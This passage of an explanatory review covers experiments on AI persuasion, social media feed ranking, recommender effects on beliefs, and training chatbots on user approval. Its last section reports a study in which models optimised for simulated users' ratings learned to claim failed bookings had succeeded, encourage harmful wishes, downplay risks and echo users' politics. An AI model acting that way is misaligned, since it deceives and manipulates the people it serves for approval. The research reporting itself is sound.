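With the personal information, GPT-4 raised the odds of greater agreement by 81.2% compared with a human opponent who lacked it. Without the information, the increase was 21.9% and not statistically significant. In September 2026, *Author Correction* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2026) corrected a calculation error and withdrew the original paper's claim that GPT-4 was significantly more persuasive with the information than without it. The corrected estimate for that comparison is still a 48.7% increase in the odds, but the 95% confidence interval runs from a decrease of 2.9% to an increase of 127.6%, so the experiment was too small to distinguish no benefit from a very large one.

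The 2025 studies by Hackenburg and colleagues were large enough to measure a small benefit from personalisation. They supplied personal information in three ways: in the model's instructions, in its fine-tuning examples, and to the reward model that picked its replies. The information included participants' initial attitudes and, in most versions, their demographic details and politics. The average gain was 0.43 points (95% interval 0.22 to 0.64), and no method added more than 1 point. This average is the best available estimate for a single conversation and is about a twentieth of the total effect. The targeting results from Kenya and Nigeria are also compatible with a small gain.

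That estimate leaves out some of what responding to an individual can add. Even without a profile, a model in conversation answers the participant's objections, so both groups received some tailoring. In the same studies, conversations were 41 to 52% more persuasive than a 200-word message from the same model. Part of that advantage may come from responding to the person, and part from the extra time and information. The models in these experiments also had only a few survey answers about each person, whereas an assistant with a long memory might have a record of which arguments had worked on that person before.

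### AI against human persuaders

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared current systems with skilled people in four experiments, which ran between October 2025 and May 2026 and included 18,978 conversations. Models including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 argued for positions on British policy and were instructed to supply information. The researchers did not tune the models for persuasion, and the models did not learn during the experiments.

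Participants typed messages to a partner without being told whether it was a person or a machine. Compared with a chat about something non-political, the AI moved their agreement by about 13 points. It did better than every group of human persuaders:

- Its lead over ordinary online workers was 8.2 points, and 5.6 over the best performers in a tournament among such workers.
- Professional canvassers from a fundraising firm trailed by 5.9 points.
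- It beat elite debaters, among them four world champions, by 4.6 points, although they had chosen the issues and prepared for about eight hours.

The researchers then coached 43 of the debaters for eight hours. The debaters could practise against the AI, see how much each of their earlier conversations had changed the other person's mind, and look up what the AI would have written instead. They received the same kind of feedback that Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues had used to train their reward model. Their persuasiveness rose by 1.0 point, which was not statistically significant, and the AI still led by 4.1 points. But each debater had only about 25 conversations to learn from, while the reward model had more than 56,000.

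The AI's persuasive advantage disappeared when the researchers limited it to the debaters' length and speed. Its replies normally averaged 294 words and began in under a second, whereas debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. Under the limits, the AI made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37, and its effect matched that of the coached debaters. Hackenburg and colleagues conclude that the advantage comes from delivering more information. This fits the results well, but the limits changed length, speed and number of claims together, so the experiment can't show which mattered most. The limited AI also exchanged more messages than the debaters, 6.4 turns against 4.7, so the result doesn't establish that each of its messages was as persuasive as a debater's.

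In the fourth experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. In earlier work, giving people information about an issue had been a poor way to get them to sign petitions, so the researchers told Claude Opus 4.6 to explain what a donation would achieve. Compared with a neutral chat, the model raised donations by 21 pence per person, and canvassers from a firm that had previously raised money for the charity raised them by 7 pence.

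Most of these effects faded. In September 2026, the researchers resurveyed participants from the three attitude experiments, five to ten months after their conversations. Among those who replied, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, or 14% of its original size. The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, which was indistinguishable from zero, leaving the AI 1.5 points ahead. When participants in the donation experiment received another £1 about four and a half months later, neither the AI nor the canvassers had any detectable effect on how much they gave.

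## Experiments with purpose-built feeds and recommenders

In the persuasion experiments, researchers told or trained a system to change minds, whereas designers usually optimise feeds and recommenders for engagement. Some researchers have built their own small feeds and video sites to test how a feed's choice of items affects beliefs. On these, they control the ranking rule and can question every user.

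### Five ways to rank the same posts

Burton, Herzog and Lorenz-Spreen published one such experiment, *Simple changes to content curation algorithms affect the beliefs people form*, first in 2024 and then at CHI, a human-computer interaction conference, in 2026. The main conclusions are the same in both versions, and the detailed figures below come from the 2024 one.

In the first stage, about 500 Americans voted on 72 short posts, 12 on each of six topics, with equal numbers for and against. They could upvote a post, downvote it or pass. They upvoted 57% of posts that agreed with their existing view and 24% of those that didn't. Posts that were more toxic drew more votes overall.

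Three of the topics were forecasts that nobody could check yet: whether July 2023 would be the hottest July on record (it was), whether the S&P 500 share index would be lower at the end of that month than at the end of January (it wasn't), and whether President Biden's approval rating would be above 44% (it wasn't). The other three were matters of opinion: whether platforms should never remove content, whether all public bathrooms should be gender neutral, and whether religion has been good for humanity.

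In the second stage, 995 other people rated each statement from 0 to 100, saw three of the 12 posts on it, voted on them, and rated the statement again. The researchers randomly assigned each person to one of five ranking rules:

- Random ranking drew three posts afresh for each person.
- Engagement-based ranking showed everyone the three posts with the most votes, counting upvotes and downvotes alike.
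- Personalised engagement-based ranking showed liberals the posts that liberals had upvoted most, and conservatives the posts that conservatives had upvoted most.
- Bridging-based ranking chose the posts whose upvotes were most evenly balanced between liberals and conservatives, in the hope of promoting material that both sides accept.
- Intelligence-based ranking showed liberals the posts with the largest sum of conservative upvotes and liberal passes, and did the reverse for conservatives. It was meant to bring up arguments that a person's opponents value and their own side ignores.

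The bridging rule ranks posts only by how evenly their upvotes are split between liberals and conservatives. A post with 20 upvotes from each side would rank above one with 120 from liberals and 100 from conservatives, even though far more people on both sides liked the second post.

All the rankings used votes from the first stage. Participants' own votes did not affect what they saw next, and the personalised rules used only their political side. The experiment therefore tests how the selected posts affect beliefs, but not any further effect of a system that keeps learning from each person.

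### Measuring consensus and accuracy

Burton and colleagues calculated three changes for groups of participants. T is 100 if the forecast event happened and 0 if it didn't.

change in variance = Var(revised beliefs) − Var(initial beliefs)

change in collective error = (T − mean revised belief)² − (T − mean initial belief)²

change in individual error = mean of (revised belief − T)² − mean of (initial belief − T)²

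Lower variance means more consensus, and lower collective or individual error means more accuracy. Suppose two people put the chance of an event at 40% and 80%, and the event happens. Their mean of 60 is 40 points below 100, so the collective error is 40² = 1,600. Their individual errors are 3,600 and 400, which average 2,000. If both move to 60, they agree and the average individual error falls to 1,600, but the collective error stays the same. If both move to 40 instead, they still agree, but both errors rise to 3,600. Because consensus can make a group less accurate, the researchers judged bridging by the variance on the opinion topics and intelligence-based ranking by the errors on the forecasts.

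One person's belief has no variance, so Burton and colleagues drew 10,000 groups of 100 from the roughly 200 people under each rule. A significance test on these groups would be meaningless because they reuse the same people, and drawing more groups could make the p-value arbitrarily small. The researchers reported the probability of superiority, which is the chance that a random group under one rule did better than a random group under another. A value of 50% means no difference. The table gives averages across the three relevant topics.

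| Rule and outcome | Against random | Against engagement | Against personalised engagement | Against the other alternative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bridging: change in variance | 35% | 38% | 65% | 33% |
| Intelligence: change in collective error | 67% | 17% | 60% | 57% |
| Intelligence: change in individual error | 80% | 25% | 72% | 59% |

Bridging produced more consensus than personalised engagement-based ranking, but less than three random posts did. Intelligence-based ranking was more accurate than three of the other rules but much less accurate than plain engagement-based ranking, although participants found the plain engagement feeds the least civil and most emotional. In the University of Copenhagen's *Alternative SoMe algorithms can help users form more accurate and less polarized beliefs*, Burton describes intelligence-based ranking as more accurate than both random and engagement-based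 ranking. In the 2024 figures, it was more accurate than the personalised kind of engagement-based ranking but not the plain kind.

Participants rated the personalised engagement feeds as more insightful than any others, and gave them more upvotes and fewer downvotes. Ordinary significance tests support these findings. Yet Burton and colleagues report that these feeds led to less consensus and less accurate beliefs than feeds ranked by any other rule. A platform that looked only at votes would therefore have picked the feed with the worst effects on belief. The claim about accuracy is less certain, because intelligence-based ranking beat random ranking by a wider margin than it beat personalised ranking on both kinds of error, which seems inconsistent with random feeds having been more accurate than personalised ones.

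### How strong the evidence is

The researchers decided in advance that a rule would have "partial support" if its average probability of superiority was above 51% against at least one of the other four. This threshold is very low, because even if none of the rules had any effect, each would have nearly an 80% chance of partial support, given its roughly one-in-five chance of coming last.

The probabilities are also weaker evidence than they look. Each group contains half of the people under its rule, so the groups vary about as much as the full results would if the researchers recruited 200 new people. On a single topic, the probability of superiority would have to be about 97.5% to be significant at the 5% level in a conventional test. An average could still include a decisive result on one topic, since 99%, 48% and 48% average 65%, and Burton and colleagues describe the effects as highly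 topic-specific.

The small number of posts is another reason for caution. Except for random ranking, each rule produced only one set of three posts per topic, or one set for each political side, so the results depend on those particular posts as well as on the rule that picked them. With only three forecasts, a rule could also look accurate because its posts happened to favour the outcome that later occurred. Posts predicting a record July made people more accurate in 2023, but would have misled them if the month had been slightly cooler.

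The experiment also does not show whether people would keep using a bridging feed. In the Max Planck Institute for Human Development's *Social media algorithms shape the beliefs people form*, Lorenz-Spreen says that the algorithms were deliberately simplified and that a better algorithm is of little value if users leave the platform.

*Can Randomness Fix Social Media?*, a post by the research lab ROC HCI about its own experiments, claims that adding randomness to recommendations makes people more open to differing views. That would fit with random posts doing well on consensus, but the post gives no sample sizes, effect sizes or measure of openness, so it adds little to the evidence.

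### A video site with slanted recommendations

In *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects*, Liu, Hu and colleagues (2025) tested recommendations of real YouTube videos on a site they had built to look like YouTube. They recruited 8,883 Americans for four experiments, one on gun control and three on the minimum wage. In the first three experiments, they excluded repeat participants and people who had not engaged with the site, which left 6,044 of the 7,851 recruits.

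In these three experiments, participants answered questions about the policy and came back about a week later to watch videos. Liberals and conservatives started with a video from their own side, and moderates started with one from either side at random. Participants then chose each following video from four recommendations, up to five videos in total. They spent 23 minutes on average. In the slanted version, three of the four recommendations took the same side as the video they had just watched. The balanced version offered two from each side. The loop was closed because each choice affected the next recommendations, but the rule for selecting recommendations stayed the same throughout.

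The researchers measured attitudes immediately afterwards, on a scale from 0 (most liberal) to 1 (most conservative). They could reliably detect differences of 0.02 to 0.04 between the two versions, but found almost none. Both exceptions were in the third experiment, on the minimum wage, where slanted recommendations moved conservatives 0.03 to the right and moderates who had started with a conservative video 0.05 to the right. The second experiment, on the same topic with different recruits, found neither effect.

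The recommendations changed what people watched. The slanted version raised the share of liberal videos by 6 percentage points among liberals and lowered it by 12 points among conservatives. It also changed viewing time for some moderates, adding 7.3 minutes for those who started with a liberal video in the third experiment and removing 4.9 minutes for those who started with a conservative one in the first. A recommender rewarded for viewing time would have learned to slant its suggestions for one of these groups and balance them for the other, although neither group's attitudes changed detectably.

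The fourth experiment tested the "rabbit hole" theory, in which a system recommends more and more extreme material. Each participant watched an assigned sequence of videos on the minimum wage that either stayed equally extreme or became more extreme. The increase in extremity had no detectable effect on attitudes, but the side the videos took had a modest effect on moderates. In the earlier experiments, the side of the opening video also had a modest effect on moderates when the later recommendations were slanted. Since the videos could change attitudes, it is less likely that the researchers failed to detect a large effect of the algorithm.

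Liu and colleagues argue that the burden of proof now lies with those who claim that algorithms polarise people. That seems fair for a single session on these two issues. They accept that the result could differ over months of exposure or among a small group of susceptible people.

The treatment was also weaker than "three out of four" sounds. Each slanted list favored the side of the last video watched, so picking an opposing video reversed the slant of the next list. Someone who chose at random from the slanted lists would see videos from the starting side about 62% of the time, compared with 50% for balanced lists. Over four choices, that 12-point difference amounts to about half a video, and the 6-point difference among liberals to about a quarter of one. A feed that showed one side for months would be a much stronger treatment.

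### Why the two sets of experiments differ

Three short posts seem to have changed beliefs more than 23 minutes of video did. Length of exposure can't explain this, because the longer exposure had the smaller effect. The greater contrast between conditions in the feed experiment might explain it. Burton and colleagues could replace every post in a feed by changing the rule, whereas changing the recommendations on the video site altered only a fraction of what people watched.

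The topics may also have mattered, though they probably explain some of the variation within each study better than the difference between the two studies. Few people have a settled view on where a share index will be in a month, so they can easily learn something new from a post. Opinions on gun control are much more entrenched. But Burton and colleagues also included religion, on which opinions are presumably entrenched too, and Liu and colleagues also chose the minimum wage, partly because it divides the parties less.

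Liu and colleagues compared average attitudes among liberals, moderates and conservatives, whereas Burton and colleagues used variance, which would show opposite movements that averages can miss. A probability of superiority shows how often one group does better than another but not how far beliefs moved. Liu and colleagues also corrected their significance tests for the number of outcomes they examined. Many of the differences in the feed experiment might not have been significant after such a correction, so the two sets of results may conflict less than their conclusions do.

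The experiments also differ in how much choice they gave participants. Those in the feed experiment saw whatever the rule selected, while most of those on the video site could avoid material they disliked. Participants on the video site used this freedom only modestly, picking videos from their own side 4 to 5 percentage points more often than chance, and they could not always tell from the thumbnail which side a video was on. The fourth experiment removed choice and still found no effect of rising extremity, so choice is unlikely to be the whole explanation. A more direct test would assign people on the video site to either a one-sided or a mixed sequence and let only half of them skip to something else.

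Neither team measured beliefs again days or weeks after the session, so the experiments provide no evidence about how long any change lasts.

### Beliefs about recommended films

Recommenders can also change everyday beliefs, such as whether a film is worth watching. *The Economics of Recommender Systems* (Aridor, Kluver and colleagues, 2022) reports an experiment on MovieLens that compared similar films the site hid, only asked users about, or both asked about and recommended. The main analysis covers 1,006 users over about six months.

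On the stricter of two measures, users watched about 1.2% of the hidden films, 1.4% of the films they had only answered questions about, and 3.2% of the films in the recommended group. Drawing attention to a film therefore had a small effect, and recommending it had a much larger one.

On average, a recommendation did not detectably change how uncertain users were about a film or bring their expected rating closer to the site's prediction. It did both slightly when users had been very unsure to begin with. For the most uncertain users, the estimates imply that uncertainty fell by about 0.02 on a scale from 0 to 1, and that the expected rating moved about 0.06 points towards the site's prediction on a five-point scale. *The MovieLens Beliefs Dataset* (2024) describes the experiment as showing that recommendations have a causal effect on beliefs, which is true only for users who were very unsure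 beforehand.

The measured changes in belief were too small to account for much of the extra viewing. The chance of watching a film was about 1 percentage point higher for each additional point of expected rating, and about 3 percentage points higher at the lowest level of uncertainty than at the highest. Even for the most uncertain users, the measured changes in belief would add only about 0.1 percentage points to the chance of watching, while recommending a film added between 1.2 and 1.8. Beliefs could have contributed more than this, because the researchers could not measure a changed expectation if the user had already watched the film by the next survey.

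Recommendations also led people to look for information. They raised the chance of opening a film's details page by 4.5 percentage points, from a baseline of 1.2%, while asking about a film had no such effect. Beliefs changed more when users had opened the page, but users chose which pages to open, so part of that difference may reflect an interest they already had.

### Learning about a film or following its score

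Suppose a user expects to rate a film 3 out of 5, sees that the site predicts 4.5, and raises their estimate to 4. This can be sensible, because the prediction draws on the ratings of people with similar tastes and so is evidence about a film the user hasn't seen. The same change is harder to defend after the user has watched the film, because they already know how much they enjoyed it.

Yet people seem to make that change too. In their plan for the experiment, Aridor and colleagues cite a 2003 study by Cosley and colleagues, who found that a site could raise or lower people's ratings of films they had already seen by showing them a higher or lower predicted rating. This is an example of anchoring, the tendency of people's judgements to drift towards a number they have just seen.

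Aridor and colleagues argued that a fall in uncertainty would suggest that users had learned something from a recommendation. This is reasonable but not conclusive, since an impressive score could make people feel more certain without telling them anything useful. The survey hid the site's predictions, which reduced the risk of anchoring, but users could still have remembered a score from the home page.

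An experiment could separate the two by showing some users a randomly altered predicted rating, then hiding it and asking them to rate the film after they had watched it. Both kinds of user would expect more from a film with an inflated prediction. Those who had treated the prediction only as information should disregard it once they had seen the film, while those swayed by it would still give a higher rating.

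The distinction also matters because the recommender is trained on these ratings. If a user would have rated a film 3 but gives it 3.5 after seeing a prediction of 4, the site records an error of 0.5 instead of 1. The algorithm then appears more accurate than it is, and trains on a rating that it helped to produce. In one check on their survey, Aridor and colleagues found that users' expected ratings matched, on average, the ratings they gave after watching. If displayed predictions also anchored both of these ratings, the match is weaker evidence that users knew what they would enjoy.

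## Experiments on live social media feeds

Experiments on working platforms give researchers less control than purpose-built feeds do, but participants use their own accounts, follow people they chose, and stay in the study for weeks.

### Switching X's algorithm on and off

In 2023, users of X, formerly Twitter, could choose between two feeds. "Following" showed the latest posts from accounts they followed, in chronological order. "For you", the default, used an algorithm to reorder those posts, hide some and add others from accounts the user did not follow. In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) used this setting to run an experiment without X's cooperation. They randomly assigned active American users to one of the feeds and paid them to stay on it for about seven weeks that summer. In total, 4,965 people completed the final survey.

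Before the study, 76% of participants had used the algorithmic feed and 24% the chronological one. The researchers could therefore estimate both the effect of switching the algorithm on for people who had been without it and the effect of switching it off for people who were used to it.

Switching on the algorithmic feed moved an index of political attitudes 0.12 standard deviations in a conservative direction (95% interval 0.04 to 0.21), enough to move someone from the median to about the 55th percentile. The index combined questions about policy priorities, the criminal investigations into Donald Trump and the war in Ukraine.

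Switching the algorithm off had no comparable effect. The estimated shift was 0.02 standard deviations, also in a conservative direction, and was not statistically significant. This part of the experiment had three times as many people as the other, so the estimate is fairly precise. The reported p-value implies a 95% interval that excludes any liberal shift larger than about 0.03 standard deviations.

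The averages for each group show the same asymmetry.

| Outcome | Chronological throughout | Algorithm switched on | Algorithm throughout | Algorithm switched off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy priorities shared with Republicans | 37.8% | 42.5% | 43.3% | 44.3% |
| Calls the Trump investigations unacceptable | 19.6% | 25.2% | 23.4% | 22.4% |
| Negative towards President Zelensky | 33.4% | 40.9% | 41.0% | 40.2% |
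| Follows a conservative account | 8.0% | 11.7% | 9.8% | 10.0% |

These are intention-to-treat comparisons, and about 85% of participants said they had mostly or always kept to their assigned feed.

Neither switch changed which party people identified with or how hostile they were towards the opposing party (affective polarisation). The University of St.Gallen's *Algorithm on X effects political views in the USA* suggests that opinions on current issues can change within weeks, while political identities may take much longer.

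The shift in attitudes seems to have come from Republicans and Independents, although the sample was too small to test this reliably. Democrats' views barely changed, even though the algorithm altered their feeds more. It raised the conservative share of political posts from 5.4% to 9.3% for Democrats, and from 52.4% to 54.2% for everyone else. So the amount of added conservative content can't explain whose views changed. Gauthier and colleagues think Republicans and Independents were more receptive to that content.

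### Why switching it off changed so little

Gauthier and colleagues attribute the asymmetry to the accounts people follow. The algorithm shows users posts by conservative activists, and some users start following those activists. If these users later return to a chronological feed, they still see the activists' posts, because that feed shows posts from the accounts they follow.

The data support the first part of this explanation well. A browser extension recorded the first 100 posts in the algorithmic and chronological feeds of participants who agreed to install it. Political activists wrote 27.3% of posts in the algorithmic feed and 21.5% in the chronological one, while news outlets wrote 11.3% and 26.7%, respectively. Conservative posts made up 17.1% of the algorithmic feed and 14.6% of the chronological one, though liberal posts were about twice as common as conservative ones in both.

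Among people who started on the chronological feed, switching the algorithm on made them follow more conservative activists, by 0.18 standard deviations. It did not significantly change how many liberal accounts they followed. By the end, the share of posts by conservative accounts in their chronological feeds was 9 percentage points higher than in the feeds of people who had never switched. That estimate is imprecise (95% interval 2.6 to 15.5) because only 599 people in the whole study ran the extension at the end.

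The researchers inferred that these new follows keep attitudes from shifting back. They did not switch the algorithm on for anyone and then off again. They observed that long-standing users of the algorithm kept following the same kinds of accounts, and kept the same views, after losing it. These users may differ from people who had deliberately chosen a chronological feed. The asymmetry remained when the researchers reweighted the two groups to match in age, education and other characteristics, but they acknowledge that a trait such as a desire for control could affect both which feed people choose and how they respond to it.

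The table gives some evidence that exposure has a lasting effect. After seven weeks, people who were new to the algorithm had come to resemble its long-standing users on all three political questions. But this comparison is also between people who had chosen different feeds.

Attitudes could also last without any new follows. Someone who decides in July that the Trump investigations are illegitimate may well still think so in September, whatever they read in between. To separate the two explanations, researchers could switch the algorithm on for seven weeks, return everyone to chronological order, and remove the newly followed accounts from the feeds of a random half. If opinions reverted only in that half, the follows were responsible. This test would be valuable because the study's researchers may have proposed the follows explanation only after seeing the results. Philine Widmer, one of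 them, says in PsyPost's *X's feed algorithm shifts users' political opinions to the right* (2026) that the team had not expected the effects to be so one-directional.

### The Facebook and Instagram experiment

In the best-known earlier experiment, *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior in an election campaign?*, Guess and colleagues (2023) worked with Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram. For three months around the 2020 US presidential election, they replaced the algorithmic feed with a chronological one for a random group of consenting users. These users spent much less time on the platforms. They saw more political content and more content from untrustworthy sources, and on Facebook they saw less uncivil content. Their polarisation and political attitudes did not detectably change.

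This null result fits a broader scepticism about blaming algorithms. Budak, Nyhan and colleagues (2024) argue in *Misunderstanding the harms of online misinformation* that people are mistaken to believe that algorithms are largely responsible for exposure to problematic content, or that social media is a primary cause of polarisation.

In a 2024 letter to *Science*, Bagchi and colleagues objected that Meta had temporarily changed Facebook's algorithm during its experiment, which reduced the misinformation users saw. If so, the comparison group was not using the normal algorithm, and the experiment could have missed an effect of that algorithm.

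The X experiment raises a different problem, which would remain even if Meta had changed nothing. Using the notation for induced shifts, the Meta experiment estimated

E[B(algorithm throughout)] − E[B(algorithm for years, then chronological for three months)]

People who ask whether feed algorithms change politics usually want to know

E[B(algorithm throughout)] − E[B(chronological throughout)]

Meta's experiment measured the algorithm's full effect only if three months of a chronological feed undid whatever the algorithm had done in the preceding years. On X, Gauthier and colleagues detected no such reversal after seven weeks without the algorithm. If they had tested only switching the algorithm off, as Meta's experiment did, they would also have reported no political effect.

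The X results don't show that Facebook's algorithm had an effect that the Meta experiment missed. The platforms differ, and few Facebook users had avoided its algorithm, whereas a quarter of the X sample had avoided X's. The Meta experiment's null result is still good evidence that giving existing users a chronological feed probably won't change their politics within a few months, and the X results support the same conclusion.

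Gauthier and colleagues find some support for their explanation in experiments that paid people to leave Facebook, which cut them off from the accounts they followed as well as the algorithm. Leaving Facebook in 2018 reduced political polarisation. In 2020 it reduced reported support for Trump, though not by enough to meet the threshold the researchers had set in advance. These experiments can't isolate the effect of ranking, because people who leave a platform lose much more than its ranking.

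### Reranking hostile posts

Switching a whole feed changes many things at once. In *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization*, Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2025) changed only one kind of content in X's algorithmic feed. The details below come from their 2024 preprint, *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes*.

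Participants installed a browser extension that intercepted their feed each time they opened X. A language model scored every political post on eight features, such as hostility to the other party, support for undemocratic practices and opposition to bipartisan cooperation. Posts with at least four of these features counted as hostile and made up about a tenth of what participants normally saw.

The experiment ran for ten days in the summer of 2024, and the first three were a baseline. In one part, with 727 people, the extension moved hostile posts far down the feed for a random group. In the other, with 529 people, it added hostile posts taken from other participants' feeds. Each part had its own comparison group with an unchanged feed.

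The day after the experiment, participants rated their feelings towards the other party from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm). Reducing hostile posts made them 2.11 degrees warmer (95% interval 0.15 to 4.06), and adding such posts made them 2.48 degrees colder (0.17 to 4.79). The researchers compare each change to roughly three years of the long-term trend in American polarisation, which makes the effects sound more durable than the evidence allows, because nobody measured them again later. Effects on anger and sadness appeared in short surveys within the feed but were no longer significant in the final survey.

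The two effects are almost equal in size, even though the first group saw 91% fewer hostile posts than its comparison group and the second saw only 23% more. If the effect were proportional to exposure, adding posts would have cooled feelings by only about 0.5 degrees. The added posts may have had an unusually strong effect because the researchers chose ones that matched participants' politics. Chance could also explain the discrepancy, since the interval for the second effect includes 0.5.

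The result appears to conflict with the 2023 X experiment, in which the algorithm had no effect on affective polarisation. But the change of feed in that experiment also brought more entertainment and fewer news posts, which could have diluted or offset the effect of any additional hostility. Piccardi and colleagues also recruited only people whose feeds were at least 5% political, and ran their experiment a few months before an election.

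Neither intervention had a significant effect on time spent, likes or reposts. A platform could apparently show fewer hostile posts without losing much engagement, though the study may have been too small to detect a modest loss. Hostile posts did not attract more engagement than other political posts, but political posts as a whole attracted more than non-political ones. An engagement-based ranking might therefore spread hostility mainly by promoting politics in general. The experiment is good evidence that hostile content can change feelings, but it did not test whether optimising for engagement shows people more of that content.

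### What users engage with and what they want

In *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* (2025), Milli, Carroll and colleagues examined what engagement-based ranking selects. In February 2023, they collected tweets from the algorithmic and chronological feeds of a group of American Twitter users. They asked the users how each tweet made them feel and whether they wanted to see tweets like it.

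The algorithm showed users more emotionally charged tweets and more tweets hostile to the other political side than a chronological feed did. Users said these tweets made them feel worse about their political opponents, and they did not prefer the political tweets the algorithm picked for them. Clicks and replies were therefore a poor guide to what people said they wanted. A platform can't defend a feed as simply giving people what they want if those people say they don't want it. But people may give answers that sound respectable, so their stated preferences aren't necessarily their true ones.

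The researchers then reordered each user's tweets by stated preference. This ranking contained less hostile content than the engagement-based one, but Pandey and Milli, two members of the team, warn that it might reinforce echo chambers, because the hostile tweets it removed came disproportionately from the other side. They add that each user's pool had only 20 tweets, ten of them picked by the algorithm, and may have lacked civil tweets from opponents.

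Nobody in this study used a feed ranked by stated preference. The researchers measured reactions to individual tweets, so the study can't show whether weeks on either kind of feed would change attitudes.

Later research suggests how a gap between engagement and preference could grow. Stanford University (2026) describes an analysis that compared the posts in people's X feeds with their personal values, measured by questionnaire. X was more likely to promote posts into the For You feed if they conflicted with a user's values than if they agreed with them. 404 Media's *X's Algorithm Feeds Off Ragebait and Impacts Democrats More, Study Finds* attributes this to users' angry replies, which lead the algorithm to show more such posts. The pattern was stronger among Democrats.

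This would be a closed loop in which a user's objections bring more of what they object to. The loop is hard to establish from records of feeds and replies, because people who see more provocative posts also have more to reply to. A direct test would have the ranking ignore replies for a random half of users. The Stanford team has built a browser extension that reranks feeds by the values users say they hold, but the team concedes that such feeds could do little more than echo people's tastes.

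### Engagement, content and ownership

The X experiment measured the effect of moving people to X's 2023 algorithm, but not how much of that effect came from optimising for engagement. Posts in the algorithmic feed averaged 13,212 likes, against 2,781 in the chronological feed. But the algorithmic feed also contained posts from accounts that users didn't follow, and X may have applied rules unrelated to engagement. News posts, for instance, may have been scarce because they drew few responses or because X deliberately lowered their ranking.

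Elon Musk's preferences may explain the conservative tilt, since he had owned X for more than six months when the experiment began. But Gauthier and colleagues point out that an earlier analysis found that Twitter's algorithm favoured right-wing content before he bought the company. Part of the tilt could also arise without any instruction from Musk. If Democrats reply to conservative posts to argue with them, an algorithm that rewards replies will show Democrats more conservative posts. Neither point rules out later changes to the algorithm for political reasons.

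The effect of engagement-based ranking also depends on who uses the platform and what they post. *New research uncovers a seemingly universal preference for lower-quality news* (Dolan, 2025) reports on an analysis of seven platforms that found users tended to engage more with news that matched the platform's dominant politics. The same ranking rule could therefore push users to the right on one platform and to the left on another.

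Researchers can remove the platform owner's influence by writing the ranking rule themselves. William Brady and his colleagues did this on Bluesky, a social network that lets outsiders build feeds for its users. According to Northwestern University's *'Diversifying' social feeds cuts exposure to toxic content, preserves enjoyment* (2026), they randomly assigned 2,000 American Democrats and Republicans to one of three feeds for the eight weeks around the 2024 election. One feed ranked posts by predicted engagement, another showed them in chronological order, and the third, called "diversified extremity", reduced the influence of extreme users and of people who post constantly.

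The engagement-based feed increased moral outrage and political content by roughly 37% before the election and nearly 80% after it, compared with chronological order. No owner's preferences were involved, so this is the clearest evidence here that ranking by engagement can itself make a feed angrier and more political.

The engagement-based feed also led users to see their network as more hostile to the other party and to underestimate how inappropriate others found toxic posts. This underestimate surprised the researchers, but a plausible explanation is that someone who sees many toxic posts may conclude that most people tolerate them. The feed did not significantly change how often users posted, liked or shared.

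These are beliefs about other users, not the policy opinions that shifted on X. Bluesky's users lean left, so a similar feed on a more mixed platform might have different effects. The experiment also did not isolate the effect of continued learning from each user.

After the election, users of the diversified feed reported enjoying Bluesky more than users of the engagement-based feed did. They also saw less toxic content, but two university accounts differ on how the feed worked. Northwestern University says that it made toxic posts less likely to appear and constructive ones more likely. Kellogg Insight's *Can We Take the Doom Out of Scrolling* says that it reduced the weight of certain accounts without judging content. If the feed ranked toxic posts lower, the fall in toxicity was a direct result of its design. If it only limited the most extreme and prolific users, the fall suggests that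 a small number of accounts had been supplying much of the toxic content.

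## What language models learn from users' approval

Engagement-based ranking changes which existing posts people see, whereas training a language model on users' approval can change the text itself.

### From a thumbs-up to a training signal

Developers commonly train language models with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which a reward model learns from people's choices between replies to the same prompt. But users of a chat assistant usually see one reply at a time, so their thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings don't provide such comparisons.

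One solution is to predict the approval itself. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025) describes how Meta did this for its Meta AI chatbot, whose users can hold a finger on a reply and choose a "Love Reaction". The researchers trained a reward model on a million examples, each containing the recent conversation, a reply, and a label showing whether the user had loved it. The reward model gives each reply a probability p of a Love Reaction, and its training minimises

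loss = −log p if the user loved the reply, and −log(1 − p) if not

The language model then learns to raise this predicted approval, along with separate scores for helpfulness and safety. A reply without a reaction counts as not loved, even if it was good. Love Reactions clustered in chats about bonding with the AI, recommendations and personal writing. People also often used them to end a conversation warmly, so a friendly goodbye may score higher than a correct answer about tax.

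Developers can also do without a reward model. Kahneman-Tversky Optimization (KTO), named after two psychologists who studied how people weigh gains and losses, trains directly on single replies labelled good or bad. It compares the model with a frozen earlier copy:

r = log(probability of the reply under the current model / its probability under the copy)

value of a good reply = σ(β(r − z))

value of a bad reply = σ(β(z − r))

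Here σ is an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1, β sets how quickly it flattens, and z is the average of r over the current model's own replies. Training maximises the total value, which makes good replies more likely and bad ones less likely. Once the model strongly favours or avoids a reply, the curve is nearly flat and that reply has little further effect on training.

### Four tests with simulated users

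Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, ran KTO in repeated rounds to see what a model would learn from approval. They began with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that its developer had already trained to be safe. Each round had four steps:

1. The current model replied to simulated users, whose situations another language model had written.
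2. A language model playing the user rated the replies from 1 to 10.
3. The top sixteenth of conversations counted as thumbs-up and the bottom sixteenth as thumbs-down. Out of 160 conversations, that would be ten of each.
4. KTO updated the model on those examples, and the updated model began the next round.

The researchers tried this in four settings.

| Setting | What earned higher ratings | What the model learned |
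|---|---|---|
| Therapy talk | Support for a harmful wish, such as gambling or violence | To encourage the wish and leave out its consequences |
| Booking assistance | No mention that a booking had failed | To claim success, or steer the user away from booking |
| Action advice | The user taking a risky step and enjoying it | To play down the risks, so that more users took the step |
| Political questions | Agreement with the user's politics | To agree strongly, even with extreme views |

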